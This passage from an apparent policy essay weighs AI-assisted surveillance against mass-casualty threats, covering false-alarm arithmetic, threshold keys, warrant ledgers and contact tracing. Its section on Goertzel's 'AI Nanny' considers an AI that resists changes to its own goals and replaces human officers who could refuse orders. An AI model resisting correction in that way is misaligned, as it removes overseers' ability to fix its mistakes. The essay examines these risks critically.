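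Soon after the attack, the law professor Michael Geist argued for making AI companies more transparent rather than having them report more users to the police (Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). Transparency has been difficult to get even in this case. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, and its attorney general said the company had refused to hand over the killer's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In October OpenAI was also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

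Attestation could settle part of such a dispute. A signed record would show which model and instructions were in use in June 2025 without disclosing anyone's chats, though it would not show whether the staff's decision was reasonable.

Readable chat histories also attract other requests. According to OpenAI's report, governments asked it for the content of users' conversations or files 75 times in the second half of 2025, and it disclosed data in 62 cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 such requests in the first half of 2026. Requests for other account information rose from 224 to 620. The number of users may have grown too, and many of these requests probably concerned serious crimes. Still, a service that deleted its conversations would have had much less to hand over.

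### Changing what the model looks for

Redirecting a language model can take a single sentence. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic wanted to know whether people were misusing Claude for political campaigning. According to Tamkin and colleagues, it gave a model each conversation in a sample and asked whether the conversation was even loosely related to American politics, voting or that year's election. The purpose was legitimate, and the model could answer only "Yes" or "No". But the prompt was a template with a blank for the question, and a government could fill it with a question about a banned church or a planned strike.

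Attestation reveals such a change only if the fingerprint covers the instructions. If the operator sends them to the enclave separately, as chatbot companies commonly do with their prompts, changing them leaves the hardware and the program the same, and the attestation still passes. Shumailov and colleagues therefore require users to be able to verify the prompt and the output rules as well as the model. Anyone allowed to read the prompt can then detect the change, but a security agency may want to keep the prompt secret so that attackers can't adapt.

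AI models sometimes refuse to help with repression. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had asked it to edit progress reports on covert operations against critics at home and abroad. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that such operators may use several companies' models, and a state building its own AI inspector would choose or train a model that obeyed.

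Even honest instructions leave many decisions to the model. "Report preparations for mass violence" does not settle whether to report an angry poem, a historian's notes on nerve gas or a plan to block a motorway. Testers can try thousands of examples, but only ones they think of, and nobody can read the model's billions of weights as they would a written set of rules.

Small differences in a prompt's wording can also affect the result. In the outside studies of Claude, Anthropic found that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems. It attributes this partly to the model and partly to its own prompt, which slightly favoured groups that clearly described harmful behaviour. It also warns that a model asked what is wrong with each conversation will find something wrong with nearly all of them. It recommends always allowing the answer "nothing notable", and a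 threat detector would need the same option.

Sealing the data makes these mistakes harder to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors are "hard to catch" because nobody can read the originals. The researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked there failed on real Claude conversations, which differed in subject and style. An inspector tested on invented plots could likewise fail on real ones. Letting independent reviewers open a small random sample of real cases would be a better check, but it would give up some of the privacy that the seal was meant to protect.

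### When the AI also acts

In Drexler's sketch, the AI reports to people, who decide what to do. There will be pressure to let the AI decide too. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with disturbing messages, and a system that watched a whole country would give reviewers far more to read. An attack could also be over before a committee met to decide on a response.

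Companies already let software take small steps by itself. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Anthropic was more cautious with Clio in 2024 and banned nobody based only on its groupings, because they might have included innocent users. A company can restore a wrongly paused account, but a mistaken arrest or drone strike is much worse, and a strike cannot be undone.

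In a 2012 article, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered the extreme case, an "AI Nanny" somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to surveillance networks around the world and in command of a large force of robots. It would stop anyone from developing technologies that threatened humanity, including more powerful AI, until people understood them better. Goertzel thought the idea deserved serious study and proposed several limits. The system would be strongly disinclined to change its own goals or to do anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals, and it would have to give up control within 200 years.

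Such a system would have no freedom officers to take bribes, spy on a former partner or sell recordings to a newspaper, and nobody would need to see the evidence. For someone who mainly fears nosy or corrupt officials, this could be the most private form of surveillance.

The system would also remove the people who can refuse to carry out orders. A ruler who wants to round up opponents normally needs thousands of police officers to cooperate, and some may resign, warn the victims or talk to journalists. Robots that obey the system would do none of this unless its designers had planned for it. The public would rely almost entirely on the people who set the system's goals and on the model having learned those goals correctly. Goertzel's limits help only if the system follows them, and a rule against doing what most people oppose would give little protection to an unpopular minority. Making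 the system strongly resistant to changes in its goals would prevent later tampering, but also make an early mistake very hard to correct.

People who stay in charge of arrests can catch such a mistake only if they see enough evidence to disagree with the system. An official who receives only a threat code, and knows that the system is usually right, has little basis for overruling it.

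## False alarms, missed attacks and threats nobody has foreseen

An official usually has to find out more about the person who set off a false alarm before overruling it, so false alarms expose innocent people, as they do with Garfinkel's sniffer dog. Even a very accurate detector raises many false alarms when the people it is meant to detect are rare.

### One alarm for every thousand people

The low end of Bostrom's guess, one person in a million, would mean 8,000 plotters in a world of 8 billion. Suppose a detector flags 99 per cent of them, along with 0.1 per cent of harmless people (its false-positive rate). It would catch 7,920 plotters, miss 80 and flag about 8 million innocent people. A flagged person would therefore have only about a one in 1,000 chance of being a plotter, even though the detector classifies about 99.9 per cent of people correctly.

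These figures are for a single scan. If the detector scanned everyone once a day, with the same independent chance of error each time, it would flag about 31 per cent of innocent people at least once a year, or nearly 2.5 billion people. The period that a quoted error rate covers therefore matters a great deal.

Bostrom predicts that a frightened public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. By that standard, a detector that caught 7,920 plotters could flag at most 792,000 innocent people, a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000. Flagging no more innocent people than plotters would require a rate of about one in a million. SecureDNA, which has the much easier task of recognising known DNA sequences, wrongly stops about one sequence in 5,000. At that rate, a detector of plotters would flag about 200 innocent people for every plotter it caught.

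An alarm can lead to a milder response than jail. Bostrom mentions, for example, barring people under weak suspicion from dangerous equipment, or requiring only people on a list to wear freedom tags. A high false-positive rate is easier to defend when an alarm briefly delays the purchase of a chemical than when it leads to an arrest.

Still, somebody usually has to investigate the people a system flags. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), an American study of counter-terrorism programmes, calls privacy-preserving examination of identifiable records "fundamentally a contradiction in terms". It argues that no system can expose only terrorists' records without a near-perfect profile of a terrorist. Some innocent people will also match the profile, and investigators will then look into their private lives.

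The phrase is accurate for the 8 million people who match in this example, because cryptography can't hide their records from the investigators who have to clear them. It is too strong for people who don't match. The Bandits protocol, for instance, would have hidden nearly everyone whose phone was near a robbed bank.

The study is more hopeful about looking for objects. A checkpoint scanner can detect whether someone is carrying a weapon without showing an image of their body. Intentions are harder to detect, because investigators have to infer them from evidence such as a person's friends, memberships and reading. The National Research Council considers inferring intentions a much greater threat to privacy than looking for signs of capability, such as training or suspicious purchases.

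### Adding a second check

The usual remedy for false alarms is to retest everyone who fails the first test. If the second test is as good as the first and their errors are unrelated, it clears all but about 8,000 of the 8 million innocent people. It also clears 79 plotters, which raises the number missed to 159.

How much privacy this protects depends on whether officers or software run the second test. If officers run it by reading files, they still read those of 8 million innocent people, which at an hour each would take about 5,000 officers a year. If software runs it inside a secure enclave, officers see only about 16,000 files, half of them plotters'.

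In practice, the errors are often related. A novelist researching nerve gas may trigger a false alarm in software that scans her messages and another in software that scans her library records. Suppose a tenth of the first test's false alarms come from people like her, whom the second test always flags too. About 807,000 innocent people then remain under suspicion, a hundred times as many as before.

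An agency that worried more about missing someone could instead investigate anyone whom either test flagged:

| Rule | Innocent people flagged | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 8 million | 80 |
| Both tests must flag, unrelated errors | 8,000 | 159 |
| Both tests must flag, a tenth of false alarms shared | 807,000 | 159 |
| Either test may flag, unrelated errors | 16 million | 1 |

The last row is also optimistic, because a plotter who pays in cash and carries no phone may escape both tests for the same reason.

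Bad data can also cause several tests to make the same mistake. The National Research Council warns that matching records from several databases can merge two people into one file. Every later test that uses the file will repeat the error, however good the test is. A second check helps most when it uses different evidence, such as whether the novelist has bought laboratory equipment.

Bostrom suggests one kind of second check in a footnote. The system would send an anonymized recording to 100 random citizens, and the authorities would receive the identifiable version only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. If each citizen had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly voting yes, a harmless recording would have less than a one in a million chance of getting ten such votes. But the citizens all watch the same recording, so their mistakes may not be independent. If it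 shows something that a fifth of people would mistake for bomb-making, it will nearly always get ten votes. Checking 8 million false alarms this way would also take 800 million viewings.

### How many people want mass destruction

Nobody has counted the people who would use such a weapon. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagines a world where everyone has a doomsday button and asks who would press it. To do so, a person would have to want everyone else to die and accept their own death. This rules out most states and political terrorists, so Torres concludes that fewer types of people would press the button than one might suspect. The most numerous type may be individuals with private grievances, like the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999.

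The security researcher Zachary Kallenborn similarly says in George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023) that most terrorists probably don't want to annihilate humanity, because they have supporters and "things they want to achieve".

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would want to exterminate humanity. They expect far fewer groups to want this, because the members would have to share an ideology that called for it. For now, such an attack would also be much harder for an individual than for a group. They conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term.

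Extreme attitudes are much more common. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in the United States, Britain and Pakistan. Between 11 and 14 per cent agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish evil people forever, and answered related questions consistently. Agreeing with this in a survey is very different from building a weapon, so the result is of little use for estimating the number of attackers.

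Bostrom's figure of 8,000 includes people who would destroy one city, while Kallenborn and Ackerman's handful refers to people who want everyone dead, so the two estimates don't really conflict. The difference still matters for monitoring, because searching everyone is harder to justify when there are fewer plotters to find. If there were only eight, the same detector would probably catch them all, but it would still flag 8 million innocent people, about a million for each plotter.

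The search could also change the number of plotters. If Ćirković is right that oppressive surveillance radicalizes people, false alarms might do so as well. Nobody knows how often, but if it happened to one wrongly flagged person in 10,000, the 8 million false alarms would create 800 new plotters.

### The 80 who get through

The damage the 80 missed plotters could do depends on the weapon. If a new technology let an ordinary person kill at least a million people, Bostrom treats death tolls of a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone as roughly equally likely. He sets the threshold for devastation at 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people.

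| People one plotter could kill | Plotters needed to kill 1.2 billion | Are 80 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | No |
| 10 million | 120 | No |
| 100 million | 12 | Yes |
| 1 billion | 2 | Yes |
| Everyone | 1 | Yes |

If nobody stopped them, the 8,000 plotters could devastate civilization in all five cases. The 80 could do it in three, so on these assumptions the detector cuts the risk by two-fifths. That is a large benefit, but in the second case the 80 could still kill 800 million people.

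Bostrom sets a higher standard than this. He says that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, states would have to prevent misuse with "virtually perfect reliability". For a detector to have a 90 per cent chance of catching all 8,000 plotters, its chance of missing each one could be no more than about one in 76,000.

Most detectors can be made to miss fewer plotters by lowering the score at which they raise an alarm, but they then flag more innocent people. Suppose the scores of plotters and of innocent people follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one setting gives the error rates used so far. Other settings of the same detector would give these results:

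| False-positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 per cent | 900 million | Probably none |
| 0.1 per cent | 8 million | 80 |
| 0.01 per cent | 800,000 | 360 |
| 0.0001 per cent | 8,000 | 2,030 |

Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the trade-off between missed plotters and false alarms is general. Meeting Bostrom's standard for misses puts about a ninth of humanity under suspicion. If the detector is instead set to flag about as many innocent people as plotters, it misses a quarter of the plotters. Only a better detector could reduce both kinds of error at once.

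Narrow monitoring therefore lowers the risk without providing the near-certainty that Bostrom's argument requires, but it is far from clear that general surveillance would provide it either. The freedom tag would do better in some cases. With "easy nukes", for example, its camera might record someone assembling the device from ordinary materials, which purchase records would not reveal. But software would still have to recognise what the camera recorded, and if it missed 1 per cent of plotters, 80 would get through.

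People also have to act on the alarms, and in the Tumbler Ridge case nobody told the police. If officials failed to stop one in ten of the 7,920 plotters in this example, another 792 would remain free, far more than the detector missed.

In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) relaxes the assumptions behind the case for worldwide surveillance one at a time and concludes that such surveillance is not a good idea as things stand. If a system has to be almost perfect to prevent a catastrophe, showing that it would catch most plotters is not enough to justify watching everyone.

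### Watching a few chokepoints

Bostrom says it might be prudent to start with partial solutions in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. In biotechnology, his examples include tracking important materials and equipment, monitoring scientists in laboratories, checking customers more carefully and protecting whistleblowers better.

False alarms are a much smaller problem at such chokepoints. Suppose a weapon requires a service that only a million people use, including all 8,000 plotters. The same detector would flag 7,920 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people. If plotters were no more common among the users than anywhere else, the service would have about one plotter, and the detector would still flag about 1,000 innocent people. That ratio is poor, but the search would affect far fewer people than a search of the whole world, and everyone affected would have chosen to use something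 that could be dangerous.

Chokepoints may be especially useful soon after a discovery. Bostrom points out that a new weapon might at first require special equipment and expertise. For several years, carefully screening applicants to certain laboratories could noticeably reduce the danger and give governments time to prepare other defences. American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already vet their staff. But Bostrom notes that attackers can look for countries with weaker rules, and that the controls focus on biological materials although information and technology increasingly matter more.

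The case for taking only these measures for now is that they impose modest burdens and many would be useful even if there is no civilization-destroying technology to discover. General surveillance would immediately intrude on everyone to prevent a catastrophe that may never become possible. Bostrom replies that partial measures cover only some scenarios and may work only for a time, so the only general protection may be much stronger policing and global governance.

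Both sides can therefore agree on where to start. They disagree about whether to prepare for a weapon that avoids every chokepoint, as "easy nukes" would. As long as nobody knows of such a weapon, the argument for monitoring only chokepoints seems stronger to anyone who gives rights much weight, but the discovery of one could quickly change that.

### Writing a query for an unknown weapon

A government can watch a chokepoint only if it knows what to look for there. Bostrom's argument is mainly about inventions that nobody has made yet, so nobody can list them in advance.

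Nielsen illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and a hot enough spark might start a fire that spread across the planet. Until the inhabitants understood the chemistry, they would have no reason to monitor anyone making sparks. Nielsen has not checked the scenario in detail, but there was a similar failure of foresight about the atomic bomb, which Admiral William Leahy, an experienced weapons expert, said would never go off.

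One response is to search for anything unusual. The National Research Council rejected this method for finding terrorists because, without some idea of what a threat looks like, a search would turn up far more harmless activities than plots, and analysts would run out of time to follow the false leads. The Council concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was neither feasible nor desirable, and that the authorities should never arrest or search anyone on the basis of data mining alone.

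It was more positive about searching for known patterns, which could come from past attacks or from analysts working out how someone would have to attack a particular target. Even if such searches find only copies of old plots, they force terrorists to try new methods that are more likely to fail.

The National Research Council also explained why success in detecting credit-card fraud doesn't mean that similar software can detect terrorist plots. Banks have large, fairly complete records and usually learn which transactions were fraudulent, so they can correct their software. They can clear up a false alarm by contacting the customer, and they can tolerate missing a few frauds. Terrorist attacks, however, are so rare that developers have few real examples to learn from. They can test software on invented plots or on records of past attackers, but neither test shows how it would handle an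 unprecedented attack.

The study's argument is qualitative, and it predates language models, which might recognise a weapon that was on no list. But developers still have no examples of attacks with an unknown weapon, so they can't measure how many a model would miss. And an instruction such as "report anything that could kill a million people" has no natural limit on what the AI must read, whereas most of people's lives are irrelevant to a narrow query, which is its main advantage.

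The study found even less support for inferring intentions from behaviour. The evidence linking physical signs to mental states was strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception and nonexistent for terrorist intent. So even if a camera detects that a traveller is nervous, it can't show whether the cause is a bomb or a fear of flying.

### Making a list of future dangers

Ćirković proposes mapping technologies before anyone invents them. Like the "tech trees" in strategy games, the map would show how one invention leads to another, so researchers could find dangerous branches early. A government could then write narrow queries for the materials and skills those branches require.

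Ćirković considers the objection that the map would be far too complex, and that surprising inventions are surprising because their links to existing knowledge are weak. He answers that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, thought nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. Ćirković therefore puts the burden of proof on those who say the mapping can't be done. This is a fair reason to attempt the map, but it gives a government little reason to rely on it, because the government would need to know that no important branch was missing.

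A good map of possible threats would also be useful to attackers. Bostrom warns that assessing risks can increase them by producing dangerous information. Nielsen thinks that naming a danger can sometimes help to bring it about. He gives the example of Ted Taylor, an American nuclear weapons designer who described a crude bomb in general terms to the writer John McPhee but deliberately left out details. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. That knowledge was not enough to build the bomb, because plutonium was very hard to get, but similar knowledge might be enough for a weapon made from common materials.

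Trying to keep a danger quiet can also attract attention to it. Bostrom cites the dispute over whether to publish certain bird flu research, in which the argument about censorship may have made the results better known. A government that added an unfamiliar chemical to a public watch list could likewise draw attention to it. If the government kept the entry secret, outsiders could not check whether the chemical was dangerous.

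A more modest approach is to monitor known hazards and add new ones as scientists discover them. This would work against a weapon that took months to build, if someone recognised the danger before an attacker did. If people could use a weapon within hours or days of reading about it, officials would have to change the query almost immediately. Software can be changed that quickly, but this also makes it easier to repurpose than physical sensors, which take longer to change.

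## Who controls the queries, the keys and the rules

An official who can change a query within hours to catch the makers of a new weapon can also change it to find members of a banned party. Critics of private monitoring therefore say that cryptography only moves trust from the people who read the data to the people who run the system. They are at least partly right, because someone has to fill each of these roles however good the mathematics is:

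| Role | What a dishonest person in it could do |
|---|---|
| Writes the query | Search for churchgoers instead of bomb-makers |
| Supplies the data | Leave out a friend or add an innocent person |
| Holds the keys | Open records without good reason, or refuse when there is one |
| Builds and updates the software | Send out a version that reports more than it should |
| Reviews the alarms | Ignore a real threat or harass a harmless person |
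| Can amend the rules | Make any of the above legal |

Cryptography still helps because it lets a society give these roles to different people. In ordinary surveillance, one agency often fills most of them and can read everything, which creates the recursive oversight problem. In a well-designed private system, the people who write queries have no keys, and the key holders can't change the software. But whoever can amend the rules can give all the roles back to one agency.

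Governments have already pressured people in some of these roles. Monteiro recounts that the FBI obtained a court order for an email provider's private encryption keys so that it could target Edward Snowden, who had leaked American surveillance secrets. Such keys protect a provider's connections to all its customers, so the order put every customer's mail at risk. In Britain, Apple withdrew an option that encrypted iCloud data end to end after the government issued an order against it. The government then tried and failed to keep Apple's legal challenge secret.

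Criminals can exploit these roles too. The software designer Ray Ozzie proposed that a seized phone should display a code, which the police would send to the manufacturer in return for an unlocking code. The computer scientist Eran Tromer saw a flaw as soon as he heard the proposal. A thief could steal someone's phone, copy its code onto a second phone and let the police seize the second one. When the police typed in the unlocking code, the second phone would send it to the thief. The police and the manufacturer would both have followed the rules while relying on false data from the thief.

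### Splitting a key among several holders

Suppose five organizations each hold a share of a threshold key, and any three of them together can use it. An attacker has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each one, and success with one doesn't affect the others. There are ten ways to choose three organizations from five, so the chance of corrupting exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 per cent. Including the chances of corrupting four or five, the total is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single key holder.

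If there is also a 5 per cent chance that one government can coerce all five holders, the chance of failure rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8 per cent. Requiring more holders to agree hardly reduces this chance, and it makes the key harder to use in an emergency. The last column below assumes that each holder is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Holders who must agree | Misuse, if holders are independent | Misuse, with a 5 per cent chance of common coercion | Proper use blocked |
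|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10 per cent | 14.5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9 per cent | 5.8 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 per cent | 5.0 per cent | 41 per cent |

Anyone who relies on a threshold key trusts its holders to be independent of one another. The American government's Clipper chip of the 1990s encrypted phone calls but let the authorities recover the key, which the government had split into two parts. The standards agency NIST held one part and a division of the Treasury held the other. The two holders had little independence because both answered to the same president.

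Holders in different countries would be harder to coerce together. But few governments would let a foreign organization veto a search for a bomb.

### Limits on the number of searches

A query budget limits the damage that dishonest key holders can do. If a country of 50 million people allows 1,000 searches a year, its government can search at most one person in 50,000 each year, which rules out mass surveillance. But 1,000 searches could still cover every member of parliament and several hundred journalists, so someone else has to check whom the government searches.

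Investigators can also get around a limit on each warrant by applying for more warrants, so someone has to count the warrants too, as in the Bandits protocol. After an attack, officials will want a higher limit, so how well it holds depends on how strict the procedure for raising it is.

### Warrants on a public ledger

Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021), in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, propose building such limits into the encryption. Their design, called ARLEAS, would let the police read encrypted messages only after they had published a notice on a ledger, a public record that anyone can read and nobody can erase. The simpler version works like this:

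1. Before the system starts, its designers fix a public policy, such as a maximum number of targets, and decide how much each notice must reveal.
2. The police ask a judge for a warrant that covers particular messages.
3. If the judge approves, the police post the notice, a proof that the warrant obeys the policy, and an encrypted form of the warrant itself.
4. Whenever someone sends a message, her phone fetches the latest post and encrypts the message twice. The recipient can open one copy. The police can open the other only if the warrant covers that message, and otherwise it reveals nothing to them about the contents.

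Older schemes depend on a master key, and a thief who copies it can read messages without leaving a trace. In ARLEAS, even a thief with the authorities' keys would first have to post something on the ledger, which contains no secret worth stealing. The public could then notice the theft, and engineers could replace the keys.

Green and colleagues stress that "abuse-resistant" does not mean impossible to abuse. A judge and a police force could still conspire to issue an improper warrant, although it would leave a public trace. Criminals could also encrypt their messages with other software first. This matters for catastrophe prevention because someone planning a mass killing has a strong reason to do so.

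The simpler version also cannot open messages sent before the warrant took effect, so investigators who identified a plotter could not read his earlier messages. A second version could open them, but it relies on an exotic kind of encryption that probably cannot exist in its general form. Green and colleagues prove that any system of this type that opens old messages would need a version of that encryption. They suggest that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse, and say they aimed to inform the policy debate, not to propose a system for real use.

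A ledger also needs readers who can act on what they find. *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (Kleppmann, 2021) proposes an oversight board that would check that every entry in a public log corresponds to a genuine warrant against a named suspect. Each entry would cover only one device, so anyone could count the devices the police had intercepted. The board would have legal powers to stop any abuse, but a legislature could take those powers away.

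### Public proof for sealed court orders

American courts already approve many searches that the public can't examine. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal the orders behind such requests so that suspects don't find out, and often forget to unseal them later. Companies are often forbidden to tell the customer too, so the person with the most reason to appeal an order doesn't know it exists.

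Secrecy also makes fraud easier. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

Frankle and colleagues propose that judges publish a commitment to each order on a ledger, along with the date the order's seal expires. A commitment is the digital sealed envelope used in Kroll's tax-audit scheme. An agency that asked a company for data would publish a commitment to its request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matched a judge's order. The company would do the same for the data it handed over. Under this scheme, a phone company that checked the ledger would have found no judge's order behind the Brooklyn prosecutor's requests.

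The courts would also publish totals without revealing individual cases. Each judge would split her figures into twelve secret shares and send one to each of twelve appeal courts, whose servers would use secure computation to add up all the judges' figures. The individual figures would stay secret as long as at least one server was honest. In tests, the system could handle hundreds of judges.

The proofs show that a request matches an order, but not that the judge was right to issue the order. Frankle and colleagues also admit that technology alone cannot ensure that the ledger matches events. If an agency and a company both wanted to hide a search, they could post nothing. They propose that judges check the ledger when prosecutors present the data as evidence. That works for ordinary crimes, but an agency trying to prevent an attack might act on the data without ever taking it to court.

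### Approval from randomly chosen citizens

If five people hold the keys, officials can identify them in advance and pressure them. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) describes a system for unlocking phones that the police have already seized. It makes such pressure harder by giving the final approval to strangers.

Each phone secretly picks a group of other phones at random, without learning who owns them. To open a phone, the police first need the consent of a set of custodians, such as courts, universities and civil-rights groups, to find out which phones it picked. Officers must then find enough of the owners in person and get a digital signature from each owner's phone. The owners don't have to unlock their phones, and they don't learn whose phone the police want to open.

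If a phone picks 18 others and needs signatures from 12, an attacker who controlled 15 per cent of all phones would have about a one in a million chance of unlocking it. With 35 per cent, the chance would still be less than 1 per cent. This is the same formula as for the five key holders, and it also assumes independence. A phone manufacturer could break that assumption by flooding the system with fake phones, although auditors would probably notice the sudden increase.

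To unlock thousands of phones, a government would have to send officers to tens of thousands of ordinary people, who could complain or talk to journalists. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler call this a social cost, and it is the main safeguard. Unlike the random citizens in Bostrom's footnote, these people see no evidence, so they can't judge whether a particular search is justified. The visits also take time, which the police may not have if an attack is close.

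Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler say the system is unsuitable for countries where a government could secretly coerce all the custodians or routinely silence the citizens. They also foresee that people might tire of these visits. Politicians could then abolish the citizens' role instead of unlocking fewer phones, and the system would lose its main protection.

### Making every search expensive

Another approach doesn't rely on honest officials, because it makes messages expensive to decrypt. In The CyberWire's interview *Crypto crumple zones* (2018), the computer scientists Charles Wright and Mayank Varia explain how this could work. A modern encryption key is one of at least 2¹²⁸ possibilities, far too many for anyone to try. If software instead chose from 2⁶⁰, a government with specialized hardware could try them all for about $1,000 in electricity, at 2018 prices. With 2⁷⁰ possibilities, decrypting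 each message would cost about a million dollars.

A government would have to solve a much larger puzzle, costing between $150 million and $2 billion, before it could try to read any message. This upfront cost is meant to keep out criminals, who might otherwise pay $1,000 to read a message worth $10,000.

The price makes mass surveillance unaffordable. If 50 million people each sent 20 messages a day, reading them all would cost a trillion dollars a day. Abelson and colleagues worried that phone scanning would make surveillance cheap, and this price would make it expensive again. Designers could also set a high price for each phone and a low one for each message on it, so that the police could afford to search one suspect's phone thoroughly.

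Wright concedes that the scheme would do little good in a country like North Korea, whose ruler could spend whatever he liked on finding his critics. It also gives weak protection to anyone whose messages are valuable enough to justify the cost of reading them, such as a candidate for high office or the head of a large company. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, a message that costs $1,000 to read today will cost about $1 in 15 years. Designers can make the puzzles harder for new messages, but not for those somebody has already stored.

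High prices cause a different problem for catastrophe prevention. They allow the police to investigate a known suspect but prevent the mass searches needed to find an unknown plotter.

### Hidden weaknesses in official cryptography

All these designs assume that the encryption has no secret flaw. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the Clipper chip's cipher and kept the design secret, and many people suspected a deliberate weakness. Outside experts examined the cipher at the government's request and found it sound, although some critics thought the experts were too close to the NSA. According to Monteiro, nobody ever found a flaw that exposed the encrypted calls. But in 1994, a researcher showed how users could defeat the part that gave the authorities access.

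Suspicion was stronger in the later case of Dual EC, an officially approved random number generator. Encryption software gets its keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. After Snowden's leaks in 2013, many experts concluded that the NSA had probably planted a weakness in Dual EC. A flaw like that would defeat a threshold key, because someone else could calculate the key even if all five holders were honest and independent.

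Publishing the algorithms helps outsiders find such flaws. As another protection, each key holder can contribute random numbers from a different source. If the software combines them correctly, the result is unpredictable as long as one source is good, even if an intelligence agency has rigged all the others.

### Two ways of tracing infections

Two systems built during the COVID-19 pandemic show why it matters whether anyone can get hold of the data. Singapore introduced the TraceTogether app early in the pandemic. Phones with the app exchanged coded Bluetooth signals and kept a record of which other phones had been close. If a user tested positive, health officials collected this record and could turn the codes back into names, because the government held the key.

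Ministers promised that TraceTogether data would be used only for tracing infections. But on 4 January 2021 the junior home affairs minister, Desmond Tan, told Parliament that the police could obtain it under the Criminal Procedure Code, as they could any other data (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The police had already used it in a murder investigation.

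Four days later, in a statement on the digital ministry's website, the government acknowledged "our error in not stating" that the code applied (MDDI, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021). According to the opposition Workers' Party (2021), the minister responsible said he had forgotten about the code when he gave his assurances.

Parliament passed a new law in early February. Bloomberg News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021) reports that it lets the police use the data for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape and drug trafficking. The government said that only officers of inspector rank or above could request the data, and that the Criminal Investigation Department would have to approve each request. These limits left the police with less power than the old code had given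 them. But the police run both checks themselves, and the law still allows much more than the public had been promised.

Apple and Google released a different system in May 2020, which many countries used for their own apps. Phones broadcast random codes that changed every few minutes, and each phone kept a private list of the codes it had received. A user who tested positive could choose to publish the codes her phone had sent. Other phones downloaded these codes and checked them against their own lists, so health ministries had no central record of who had met whom that police could demand under the criminal code.

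This design could still save lives without giving the government a list of everyone's contacts. Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the app for England and Wales, which used the Apple-Google system, had prevented between about 284,000 and 594,000 infections in its first three months, depending on the method of calculation. The estimate doesn't show that the private design worked better than TraceTogether. A central record tells health workers whom to call, whereas the Apple-Google system left it to people to act on a warning.

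The Apple-Google system also required some trust in the two companies, which wrote the software, could update it, and decided what public health agencies could do with it. For example, they barred apps that used the system from collecting location data. The ban protected privacy, but it also meant two private companies were setting rules for elected governments.

### Function creep

TraceTogether is an example of function creep, the later use of a monitoring system for purposes other than the one it was built for. Nobody had to plan this, because the data existed, the police had a general power to obtain data, and a murder gave them a good reason to use that power.

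In the debate on the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, Tan gave members examples of crimes and asked "would we really say that the information should not be used". The question is hard because each example has a victim, while the harm from a broken promise is spread thinly over everybody. If a system were built to find mass killers, people would soon ask the same question about using it to find a single killer, then perhaps a kidnapper or a drug dealer.

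The best protection is for the system not to have the information. A radiation portal detects only radiation, so it can't help with a kidnapping, however sympathetic the case. Software that can interpret everything could be used for such cases, so it would need legal limits as well as technical ones. A law could make the authority to use the software expire unless the legislature renews it. This would slow function creep, but a determined majority could still repeal the law.

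### A system that a later government inherits

A hostile government might gain control of the key without breaking any of these rules. Suppose five key holders serve staggered five-year terms, and the government appoints one new holder each year. After three years, a new government would have chosen three of the five, enough to use the key. Longer terms would delay this, and it would be harder if courts, opposition parties and professional bodies chose some of the holders. But the government could also try to change how holders are chosen.

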